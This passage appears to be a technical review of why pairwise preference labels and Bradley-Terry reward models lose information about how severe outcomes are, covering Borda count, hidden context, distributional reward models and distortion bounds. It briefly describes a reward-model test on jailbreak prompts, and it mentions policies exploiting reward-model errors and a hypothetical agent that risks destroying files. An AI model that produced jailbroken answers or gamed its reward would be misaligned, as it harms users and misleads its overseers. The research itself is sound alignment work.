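Covering a gap of 10,000 in steps of 2 takes 5,000 steps, and intermediate outputs can be hard to find when the agent either destroys the files or doesn't. Random sampling makes the shortage worse. If one output in 1,000 is disastrous, about one random pair in 500 includes a disaster, and only one in a million includes two. Unless developers deliberately write or collect examples, the dataset will have almost no comparisons between a bad disaster and a worse one.

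When a developer infers a large gap directly from rare reversals, the estimate also depends on the assumed form of the noise. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that the difference between a rater's biases towards the two outputs follows a logistic distribution. If it follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. The two curves are very similar near even odds but diverge at the extremes. If they are scaled to match for small gaps, one reversal in 149 implies a gap of 5 with logistic noise and 3.9 with Gaussian noise. One reversal in 22,000 implies gaps of 10 and 6.2 respectively, and one in 485 million implies 20 and 9.4. Ordinary slips matter even more. If raters press the wrong button once in 200 comparisons, even an enormous gap looks like one of about 5.3.

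Short steps reduce both problems, and Kallus's methods learn the curve from the data. Neither helps if raters' sensitivity changes with the stakes. A person who easily notices the difference between losing no time and losing two minutes may not care about the difference between losing 8,000 minutes and 8,002. Suppose raters respond to ratios and prefer the smaller of two losses 88% of the time when one is double the other. Each doubling then adds 2 to the score gap. If a one-minute loss scores −1, a loss of 10,000 minutes is about 13 doublings worse and scores about −28. The agent's average score is then about +0.97, so training still favours it over the safe policy. If the disaster were 1,000 times worse, the average would fall only to about +0.95.

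Bradley-Terry scores fit these raters' choices between losses perfectly, but they track the logarithm of the loss, even with a complete chain of comparisons, logistic noise and unlimited data. No statistical test on the labels could reveal the problem, because nothing in them distinguishes raters who care about each extra minute lost from raters who care about each doubling of the loss. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as what people would pay to avoid each outcome.

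Chains also fail when the ease of a choice has little to do with its importance. Suppose a prompt about medicines has three answers: a correct one, one with a spelling slip, and one with a dangerous dose. Raters prefer the correct answer to either of the others 99% of the time. If nobody compares the two faulty answers, the reward model scores both about 4.6 below the correct one. If raters do compare them, and prefer the misspelled answer 99% of the time, the best fit puts it 3.9 below the correct answer and the dangerous one 7.8 below. The extra comparison gets the order right, but the dangerous error is scored as exactly twice as bad as the spelling slip. The scores would be the same whether the dose caused a rash or a death, as long as raters chose equally consistently.

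### What the fitted scores represent

Instead of assuming that true scores exist, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the probability ω that one output beats another when a dataset compares them. They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

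Here the KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted probability is from the actual one, and the average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If some set of scores can reproduce all the probabilities, an ideal fit with unlimited data will reproduce them. Otherwise, it will find the closest match by this measure. The formula doesn't include utility, so severity can affect the scores only by changing how often an output wins or which pairs the developer collects.

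Pukdee and colleagues also show that suitable scores exist whenever winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions, and that any choice probabilities that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have arisen this way. An output's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. An output nine times as common among winners as among losers scores log 9, or about 2.2.

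Developers can produce such data on purpose by taking every winner from a good model and every loser from a bad one. The formula then gives a very low score to a harmless verbal habit that only the bad model has. Any answer that both models produce equally often scores 0, even a disastrous one.

With limited data, the guarantee on the accuracy of estimated score gaps weakens as the range of scores grows. Pukdee and colleagues bound the average squared error in score gaps, and their bound contains the same factor of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) as above, evaluated at the largest gap the model allows. Raising that gap from 10 to 20 makes this factor about 22,000 times larger. This is a worst-case bound, so actual errors may be much smaller.

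The bound also depends on connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the outputs and corresponds to the chain. In experiments with 16 synthetic items, the researchers varied how losing outputs were distributed. When the losers were mostly very poor or mostly very good, connectivity was low and the network ordered items less accurately. Comparing only excellent answers with terrible ones can therefore leave out the intermediate comparisons that a chain needs.

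### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the sizes of rewards right, because its purpose is to identify good outputs. They require only order consistency, which means that an output with a higher true reward than another must also get a higher score, even if the two outputs answer different prompts. Any increasing transformation of the true reward qualifies. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each output will win its comparison, and using the classifier's score, before it is converted to a probability, as the reward.

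The argument holds for best-of-*n* sampling, in which a system draws several outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms doesn't change which output scores highest. The argument also holds for a policy that can give its best output on every prompt.

An increasing transformation of the rewards can change which policy has the higher average. The logarithmic scores above rank every outcome correctly, with the disaster last, but they give the risky policy a higher average than the safe one. Training on transformed scores can therefore favor the wrong behavior whenever the policy can't distinguish the dangerous run from the others.

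Even when the policy can avoid the disaster, the KL penalty makes the size of the gap matter. Suppose the reference policy gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in 1,000, the penalty's strength β is 1, and the disaster scores 5 below the alternative. Training then reduces the disaster's frequency to about one in 148,000. A saturated score can therefore still suppress a disaster that the policy controls, and a smaller β would suppress it further. But whether one in 148,000 is rare enough depends on how bad the answer is, which the preference order does not show.

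*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites recent evidence that a reward model's accuracy in ranking pairs often correlates poorly with a language model's performance after RLHF, which suggests that order is not all that matters. The paper proposes weighting each misranking by how much it hinders policy training. The weighted measures usually predict performance better, although the correlation can still be weak. The result shows that misrankings differ in importance, but because "harm" in the paper means harm to the training process, it doesn't measure how dangerous they are to users.

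Selecting reward models by ranking accuracy alone can favour training that discards the size of score differences. In another of their synthetic experiments, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ranks, which kept the order but erased differences in size. The network learned the order more accurately from these ranks, especially when it had few comparisons.

### Measurements on trained reward models

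A direct test would check whether a reward model's scores fall in proportion to the known harm of mild and severe failures. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 are less direct, and many concern confidence. *WildReward* (2026) uses the score gap between two responses to estimate the chance that a model has ranked them correctly. After fitting a curve from gaps to probabilities, the researchers found an average calibration error of only 2.76%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate on RewardBench 2. Good calibration means that score gaps predict choices, but a well-calibrated model can still give a spelling slip and a lethal dose the same score if raters reject both equally often.

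The same score gap can also mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt. Policy training averages scores over prompts, so it gives equal score gaps equal weight even where they correspond to different gaps in rank.

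Afsharrad and colleagues come closer to measuring size. They used pairs people had labelled on a seven-level scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. They took three reward models trained with simple adjustments for preference strength, which a plain Bradley-Terry model doesn't have. They then froze the models' scores and fitted cut-offs to translate each score gap into a level. On 448 test pairs, the cut-offs predicted the exact level for 11% to 16%, about the same as random guessing among seven levels, and came within one level for 37% to 49%. A model that learned its scores and cut-offs together predicted the exact level for 30% and came within one level for 73%.

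The same researchers found that a plain Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs incorrectly, with an average gap of 3.8 in the wrong direction and some gaps as large as 20. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 20 means odds of 485 million to one in favour of the output that the benchmark marks as worse. The model trained on the seven-level labels made 282 errors, none with a gap above 2.5. Its gaps may be smaller partly because its scores are on a smaller scale, since score units are not comparable between models and its training penalised large cut-offs. Still, the plain model's errors show that a large score gap can appear without any evidence of a large difference in quality.

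A reward model might contain information about severity even if its score does not reflect it well. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this information by training a simple classifier on reward models' internal representations. The classifier's accuracy at separating harmful from harmless outputs ranged from 54.5% for UltraRM-13B to 90.9% for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B. With a third category for minor harm, the figures fell to 48.0% and 87.3%.

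Those tests cannot show whether a model recognises a catastrophe, because the researchers merged moderate and severe harm into one category. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the source of the labels, moderate harm usually breaks the law and may seriously injure individuals, while severe harm is widespread, lasting and takes national or international resources to recover from. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical reasoning, has the opposite gap. Its test set of 6,500 cases includes 3,318 critical ones but only 17 minor ones, too few for a reliable comparison. These severity levels come from a fixed rule rather than physicians' ratings.

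*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, uses an explicit scale to count severe errors more than mild ones. It weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1 : 8 : 24. The researchers chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of models, so the ratios do not measure how much patients suffer.

Reward models for robots also struggle with rare failures. *Position* (2026) reports that GVL, which uses a general vision-language model to score a robot's behaviour, is poorly calibrated on failures critical to safety or quality because its pretraining data contain too few of them. More examples would help a model recognise such failures, but pairwise labels on those examples still wouldn't specify how bad the failures are.

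When AI judges provide the labels, they may disagree with people about which errors matter. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) found that people's ratings of colour errors and age errors differed by about 20 points, while GPT-4o's differed by about 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The errors in this experiment were not dangerous.

Numerical rewards can get sizes wrong as well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a rubric that added up points for separate criteria by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, while naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3. After a model was trained on this reward, its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two AI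 judges compared its answers with the untrained model's in pairs, without seeing a rubric, and preferred the untrained model's 66% and 94% of the time. The pairwise comparisons therefore detected a decline that the numerical reward had encouraged.

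## Averaging over people and unseen circumstances

A reward model gives each output a single score for a given prompt, but the same output can be worth different amounts to different people. Advice to take a standard dose of a painkiller may suit most adults but endanger someone with kidney disease. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the rater is, facts that only the rater knows, momentary mistakes, and the instructions the rater received, which can differ within a dataset because developers often merge labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness.

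The main example is an assistant that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company behind it asks customers, among other things, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often.

Suppose that 80% of students have no use for the message and lose 1 by reading it, while the other 20%, who are low-income, gain 20 because it shows them how to afford college. An answer without the message is worth 0 to everyone. Adding the message is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 per student on average, but the answer that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons. The message is worth including if low-income students gain more than 4 from it, but the labels are the same whether they gain 1, 20 or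 20,000.

If students stated their family's income in the prompt, the reward model could learn to score the message high for low-income students and low for the rest. Knowing which of the two answers each group preferred would then be enough to choose correctly each time. Without that information, the model has to merge the two groups' votes into one score.

### Fitted scores follow the Borda count

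To describe this merging, let *u*(*a*, *z*) be the utility of output *a* in hidden context *z*, and let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of contexts in which *a* is worth more than *b*, with ties counted as half. If raters compare *m* outputs for the same prompt, the Borda count of *a* is its average share of wins:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The sum includes the comparison of *a* with itself, which counts as a tie. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs exactly by their Borda counts if it has unlimited data, all pairs are compared equally often, and each output has its own score.

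The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to the score *r*(*a*) can lower the loss, which requires that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \mathrm{BC}(a)$$

The left side is the average win rate the model predicts for *a*. It rises with *r*(*a*) in the same way for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They explain that the rule rewards broad acceptability more than strong support, so it tends to pick a compromise that few people object to. Critics of the rule say this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

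In the grant example, a majority outvotes a minority with more at stake. Borda count can also fail to rank the best option first even when a majority prefers that option. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, output A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people prefer the output with the higher average. But B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60%, which gives B a Borda count of 0.60 against A's 0.57. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although B's average value is less than half of A's.

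That ranking also depends on which outputs the developer sampled. If the set contains two extra paraphrases of B, comparisons with C become rarer, and A moves ahead, 0.58 to 0.56. Halpern and colleagues say this sensitivity to near-duplicates is especially likely with language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. One remedy they report is to give less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide how to measure closeness.

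A real reward model can't set each output's score separately, although the Borda theorem assumes it can. Halpern and colleagues discuss a theorem about reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can score an output higher than an alternative that every annotator prefers, because training fits the weights to all the comparisons together and may get one wrong if it has little effect on the total loss. A dangerous output can therefore score higher than the safe alternative even when every annotator agrees that it is dangerous.

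### Why extreme utilities lose weight

Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite the Borda count as an average over people or circumstances:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

Here *F_z* is the cumulative distribution function of utilities in context *z*. It converts a utility into a percentile, the share of candidate outputs that have lower utility in that context, with ties again counted as half. Expected utility averages *u*(*a*, *z*) directly, whereas Borda count averages these percentiles.

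If one person's utilities for the candidates roughly follow a normal distribution, *F_z* is S-shaped. Raising an output from the mean to one standard deviation above it moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Raising it from two standard deviations to three adds only about 2 points, and any further improvement adds less than 0.14 points. The curve also flattens at the bottom, so making an output a thousand times worse barely changes its percentile if it is already worse than nearly all the alternatives.

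Suppose that, among ten pieces of advice, low-income students rank the grant message first and high-income students rank it last. Its percentile is 0.95 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, so its Borda count is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. An answer that every student ranks near the middle scores higher, at about 0.5. The grant message's percentile among low-income students would still be 0.95 if the grant were worth a thousand times more.

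The Borda count is an average win rate, so the limit on how far a rare event can move a win rate also applies to small groups of people. If a standard answer would kill one reader in a thousand, and one label in a thousand reflected that reader's interests, the answer's Borda count would fall by at most 0.001.

The flattening depends on which outputs raters compare. If each person's utilities were spread evenly over the same range, *F_z* would be a straight line and Borda count would rank outputs by their average utility. If the ranges differed, Borda count would rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so a student with 20 points at stake would count no more than a student with 1. This discards the information that makes the grant message worthwhile, though some people would defend it as equal treatment.

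Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be quite dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, so they don't recommend always giving those preferences their full weight. Suppose 1% of raters value any answer that recommends vaccination at −1,000, and everyone else values it at +1. The average is about −9, so a system that maximised average utility would drop the recommendation for everybody, whereas under Borda count the 1% could lower its score only slightly. Raters who know that strong feelings carry more weight also have a reason to exaggerate them. Borda count limits how much any one rater can gain from strategic voting, though a rater can still help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

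So the cap limits the influence of both zealots and patients. To treat the two groups differently, a developer needs to know why a utility is extreme, and in particular whether an answer would offend someone or injure them. A pairwise label doesn't record the reason for a choice.

### When comparisons recover the average, and when they can't

In some conditions the learned order does match expected utility. Write *u*(*a*, *z*) as an average *ū*(*a*) plus a deviation ε(*a*) that depends on the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank outputs by *ū* if the deviations are independent between outputs, all follow the same distribution, and meet a mild technical condition. Of two outputs, the one with the higher average then beats any third output at least as often as the other does, so its Borda count is also higher. Ordinary slips of judgment fit these conditions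 fairly well, because they are about as likely for one output as for another.

Rare disasters don't fit the assumption that deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every policy. In the example of the file-deleting agent, the safe policy never deviates from its average, while the risky one is 10 minutes above its average in 999 of 1,000 runs and about 9,991 minutes below it in the other. That difference in distributions is the reason for choosing the safe policy.

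No method of fitting scores to preference labels can solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that produce identical labels. Output A is worth 0 to everyone in both. In the first population, output B is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1. In the second, B is worth +1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. B wins half its comparisons in both populations, so an algorithm given only the labels must rank A and B the same way for both. That ranking will be wrong for one of them, even with unlimited data.

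This is consistent with Kallus's proof that choice probabilities can reveal the relative size of score gaps, because the proof assumes that one set of gaps explains everybody's choices. Hidden context violates that assumption, even when people choose noisily. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal scores, the observed win rate is an average of σ(gap) over people. Two populations can have the same average of σ(gap) but different average gaps, because σ is nonlinear.

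Knowing which labels came from the same person helps show how preferences vary across a population. With only one comparison from each person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of an output. Most datasets combine labels anonymously, so they don't preserve which labels came from the same person.

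### Reward models that predict a range of scores

Developers can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each output. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. The probability that *a* beats *b* is then

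$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts either version to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

One synthetic test used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option's utility equalled its number *a* up to 0.8. Above that point, a hidden coin flip made the utility either 2*a* or 0, so the average was still *a*. Standard training followed the Borda count, which ranks an option with an average utility of 0.9 the same as one with an average of 0.4. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide spread of scores above 0.8.

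The researchers then tested language models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They used Bai and colleagues' dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the type of prompt often revealed which standard applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They trained Llama-2-7B reward models on the combined labels, then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful.

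A standard model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time. One trained only on harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than a coin flip at judging helpfulness. The models trained on both gave these results:

| Reward model | Score used for ranking | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
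| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of scores increased the preference for jailbroken responses when responses were ranked by their mean score. Risk-averse scoring, which ranks each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, reduced it. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The distributional model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the article's 1st percentile was lower. With the categorical model, risk-averse scoring lowered the preference for jailbroken responses to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, but accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower.

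The result shows that a reward model can detect a conflict between two standards from labels that don't record which standard produced them. However, the relabelling made that conflict unusually strong, and the researchers tested only the reward models' rankings and did not train a chatbot on them. The hidden context was also common, since about half the labels followed each standard. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 cases lies below the 1st percentile, so it would not change this score even if the distribution were perfectly accurate. CVaR, the average within a chosen worst fraction of cases, would include it.

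Risk-averse scoring also works against rare excellent outcomes. Some students rank the grant message first and others rank it last, so a distributional model would tend to give it a wide spread and a 1st percentile even lower than its mean suggests. The spread comes from disagreement in the labels and doesn't measure how much the message helps those who need it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) also argue for distributional reward models with pessimistic scores in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They focus on a reward model's own errors, which a policy can exploit to earn high scores without giving better answers. More data can reduce these errors, but it doesn't remove disagreement between people.

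### Distortion

Since comparisons can't always identify the best output for a population, it is useful to know how much average utility a method might lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt a measure from voting theory called distortion. They consider one prompt at a time, which leaves out the losses that arise when one policy must serve many prompts. Each user has a utility *u*(*y*) between 0 and 1 for every output *y*, and prefers *y* to *y*′ with probability σ(η(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y*′))). The number η measures how reliably users choose what is better for them. The average utility of a policy π over a population 𝒰 is

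$$A(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[u(y)]$$

If a training method *f* produces the policy π_*f* from unlimited comparisons, its distortion is

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal{U},\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\,\tau}\; \frac{\max_{\pi:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\tau} A(\pi)}{A(\pi_f)}$$

The numerator is the best average utility that any policy can achieve with a KL divergence of at most τ from the reference policy, and the method is subject to the same limit. The supremum is the worst case over populations, reference policies and limits. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it always achieves at least half of it.

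A rare excellent outcome is enough to make some loss unavoidable. Suppose users choosing between an answer they value at 0 and one they value at 1 pick the worse answer 1% of the time, which makes η about 4.6. About 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first group almost always picks the special answer, while the rest have so little at stake that they pick against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. If each user supplies only one comparison, the labels don't reveal which answer is special, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

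Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds, where "about" refers to large values of η:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on departure from the reference policy | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most of order η² | At least exponential in η; unbounded if the developer doesn't draw the two outputs in a pair independently |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
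| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning, the method of Munos and colleagues, seeks the same kind of minimax equilibrium as in Christiano's post. It achieves the lowest distortion possible from this kind of data, because its policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues convert this bound on wins into a bound on utilities by enclosing the logistic curve between straight lines, which weakens the guarantee by a factor of about η/2. Their proof for unconstrained RLHF makes this conversion twice, so the factor is squared. At η = 4.6, Nash learning is guaranteed to achieve at least 43% of the best average utility, and RLHF only 18%.

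These figures depend on the assumption that users make the wrong choice 1% of the time even when the difference in utility is largest. When stakes vary widely, η can be far higher. Suppose outcomes range over 10,000 minutes of an engineer's time, and when two outcomes differ by one minute, users pick the better one 73% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, that minute is worth 0.0001, so η must be 10,000, and the best possible guarantee becomes a factor of about 5,000.

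RLHF's exponential distortion has a different cause. Suppose η = 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but 16 people in 100,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Most people almost always choose C over either A or B, so their mild preference for A over B hardly affects the win rates against C. The minority chooses B over C almost every time, which gives B a slightly higher win rate against C than A has. If nearly all the data compare A or B with C, the reward model scores B above A. Suppose also that the reference policy hardly ever produces C and that the KL limit prevents much change in that. The remaining choice is between A and B, and training favors B, although A's average utility is 625 times as high. In this case, standard training gives a small group with strong preferences too much influence.

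The example requires preference data full of an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. In reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which Haghtalab also co-wrote, attributes the exponential loss to this mismatch and not to RLHF itself. The paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within fixed limits. *B* is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequency in the preference data and its frequency under the reference policy. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the distortion grows roughly as η*B*. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most proportional to η, which is the best possible growth rate.

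The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because users disagree. The theorem supports this for average utility when developers sample the comparisons from the model they are about to train. Developers don't always do this. The engineers of Olmo 3 deliberately paired responses with much worse ones. If an output is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy's own answers, *B* must already be about 7. A method whose distortion is proportional to η can still lose a great deal when η is large.

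Rare disasters also have little effect on distortion, because it is a ratio of utilities measured from the worst possible outcome. If the file-deleting agent's 10,000-minute loss counts as 0 and its one-minute saving as 1, a safe run is worth 0.9999. The safe policy then averages 0.9999 and the risky one 0.999, so choosing the risky policy gives a ratio of only 1.0009, even though the company loses about nine minutes per run. Distortion is more sensitive to missed triumphs. On the corresponding scale, the policy that spends a minute per run checking backups and occasionally saves 10,000 minutes has ten times the average utility of the safe policy.

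### Labels that hide disagreement

These results all use the share of people who prefer each output, but developers usually pay only one rater to label each pair. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite the known faults of Borda count. With one label per pair, each recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so an output's Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beats. If the data cover every pair and one output beats all the others, the reward model must rank it first.

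Xiao and colleagues call this success "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring more raters. They recommend recording only the majority's choice when several people label a pair. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the earlier three-output example, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so majority labels put A first, and A also has the highest average utility.

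However, an output that wins when each pair gets only one label may not be the population's favourite. If 60% of people prefer an output to each of eight rivals, and a different rater labels each pair, the chance that all eight labels favour it is under 2%. A reward model also learns from similar pairs across many prompts, where different raters' labels conflict, so it tends to recover the proportions of people who prefer one output to another, which Borda count averages.

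Replacing each label with the majority's choice also removes any remaining influence of the minority's interests. With ordinary labels, the grant message wins 20% of its comparisons. If the reference policy includes the message half the time and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, the trained policy includes it in 20% of answers, matching its win rate. Xiao and colleagues treat this kind of matching as a minimal requirement for fairness, since a model that always gives the majority's favourite ignores everyone else. With majority labels, the message loses every comparison, and continued training pushes its probability towards zero.

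Finding the output that beats every other also doesn't protect people from severe harm. Suppose A is still worth 10 to 60% of people, but is worth −100 instead of 0 to the other 40%. Its average utility falls from 6 to −34, but no comparison changes, so majority labels still put it first. Borda count still favours B, which was the wrong choice before the change but is now the right one.

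## One model for many prompts: why rarely decisive strategies lose

The size of an outcome can get lost even when raters agree. Suppose a single rater labels every comparison and never makes a mistake. One model still has to handle millions of different prompts, and it can't follow a separate rule for each. It relies on habits, such as checking a calculation twice or asking before it deletes a file, and it carries them from prompts where they matter to prompts where they don't.

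If a habit lowers quality by *c* on every prompt but adds a much larger amount *G* on a fraction *p* of them, it raises average quality whenever *pG* exceeds *c*. But a model with the habit wins only a fraction *p* of its comparisons with a model that lacks it. The policy that checks the backups on every run is an example. If a model could recognise the runs where a check would find something, it would check only those and would win or tie every comparison. The average quality lost by relying on pairwise labels therefore depends on how well a model can tell which prompts would benefit from the habit.

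Ordinary training seems to make such trade-offs too. In the DPO run from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, the model got steadily worse on some prompts throughout training, which random fluctuation is unlikely to explain.

### Post-training as routing

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a theorem about this problem. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of capabilities, called circuits, each of which can respond to any prompt. One might work through a problem cautiously, while another answers directly. In this framework, post-training adds no capabilities and only changes which one the model uses for each prompt.

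The routing has two steps. A function φ, which the developer can choose only from a limited set Φ, sorts prompts into internal representations. A function *g* then assigns each representation a capability, or a random mixture of capabilities. Prompts with the same representation get the same treatment, and since prompts far outnumber representations, many have to share one. The developer wants the routing with the highest average utility:

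$$\max_{\phi \in \Phi,\; g}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim g(\phi(q))}\big[u(q, s(q))\big]$$

Here *s*(*q*) is the response that capability *s* gives to prompt *q*.

This is a simplification, because nobody can list a real network's capabilities. To support it, Zhao and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example can improve reasoning, and that models learn to reason better even from examples that contain mistakes. Both findings make sense if post-training mostly brings out what a model can already do.

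For any prompt and any two capabilities, the rater in this setting truthfully reports which response has the higher utility, as often as the developer asks. If the rater reported each response's utility instead, even with noise, standard reinforcement learning would eventually find the best routing.

In the smallest example, the model can't distinguish three prompts and must use one capability for all of them. These utilities fit the example's rankings and totals:

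| | Capability A | Capability B | Capability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda points (2 for first place, 1 for second) | 4 | 2 | 3 |

C is the best choice for the three prompts together, but it doesn't come first on any of them. It is slightly worse than the top choice on prompts 1 and 2, but it avoids A's failure on prompt 3. Borda count and standard RLHF both pick A. If C were worth 0.01 on every prompt instead of 0.9, every ranking would stay the same, and A would be the right choice.

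A reward model that can tell the three prompts apart doesn't solve the problem. The labels for each prompt record only a ranking, and it is perfectly consistent, so training spaces the three scores evenly, for example at +2, 0 and −2. Across the three prompts, A's scores add up to +2, C's to 0 and B's to −2. The policy still has to use one capability for all three prompts, so training still favours A.

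### How large the loss can be

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, as Gölz and colleagues do. They prove that for any pretrained model with *m* capabilities and any training method that uses only these labels, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least of order √*m*. The result requires that prompts vastly outnumber both capabilities and representations, and that the set Φ not be too large.

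The proof first divides the prompts at random into *k* groups, with *k* about √*m*. Because there are so many prompts, there is a division in which each group makes up a roughly equal share of the prompts behind the typical representation, whichever available sorting function φ the developer chooses. Prompts in group 1 rank capability 1 first, prompts in group 2 rank capability 2 first, and so on, with the remaining capabilities in a fixed order.

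The training method takes these rankings as input and produces a policy. For each representation, the policy gives at least one of the *k* top-ranked capabilities a probability of at most 1/*k*. The proof sets the utilities only after the policy is fixed. For prompts that rank this neglected capability first, its utility is almost 1 and every other capability's is almost 0. For the other prompts with the same representation, every capability has a utility of about 1/*m*. These utilities are consistent with the rankings, so the training method had no information about which group had the most at stake.

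With 100 capabilities and ten groups, the policy uses the neglected capability at most a tenth of the time, and that capability matters for only a tenth of the prompts. It therefore adds at most 0.01 to the average. The other prompts, where the choice of capability makes little difference, add about 0.009, for a total of at most about 0.019. A policy that always used the neglected capability would average 0.109, nearly six times as much.

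The bound is a worst case, with utilities chosen to defeat a particular method, so it doesn't predict the loss in an ordinary training run. It also weakens as a model gets better at distinguishing prompts, and becomes trivial if each prompt has its own representation.

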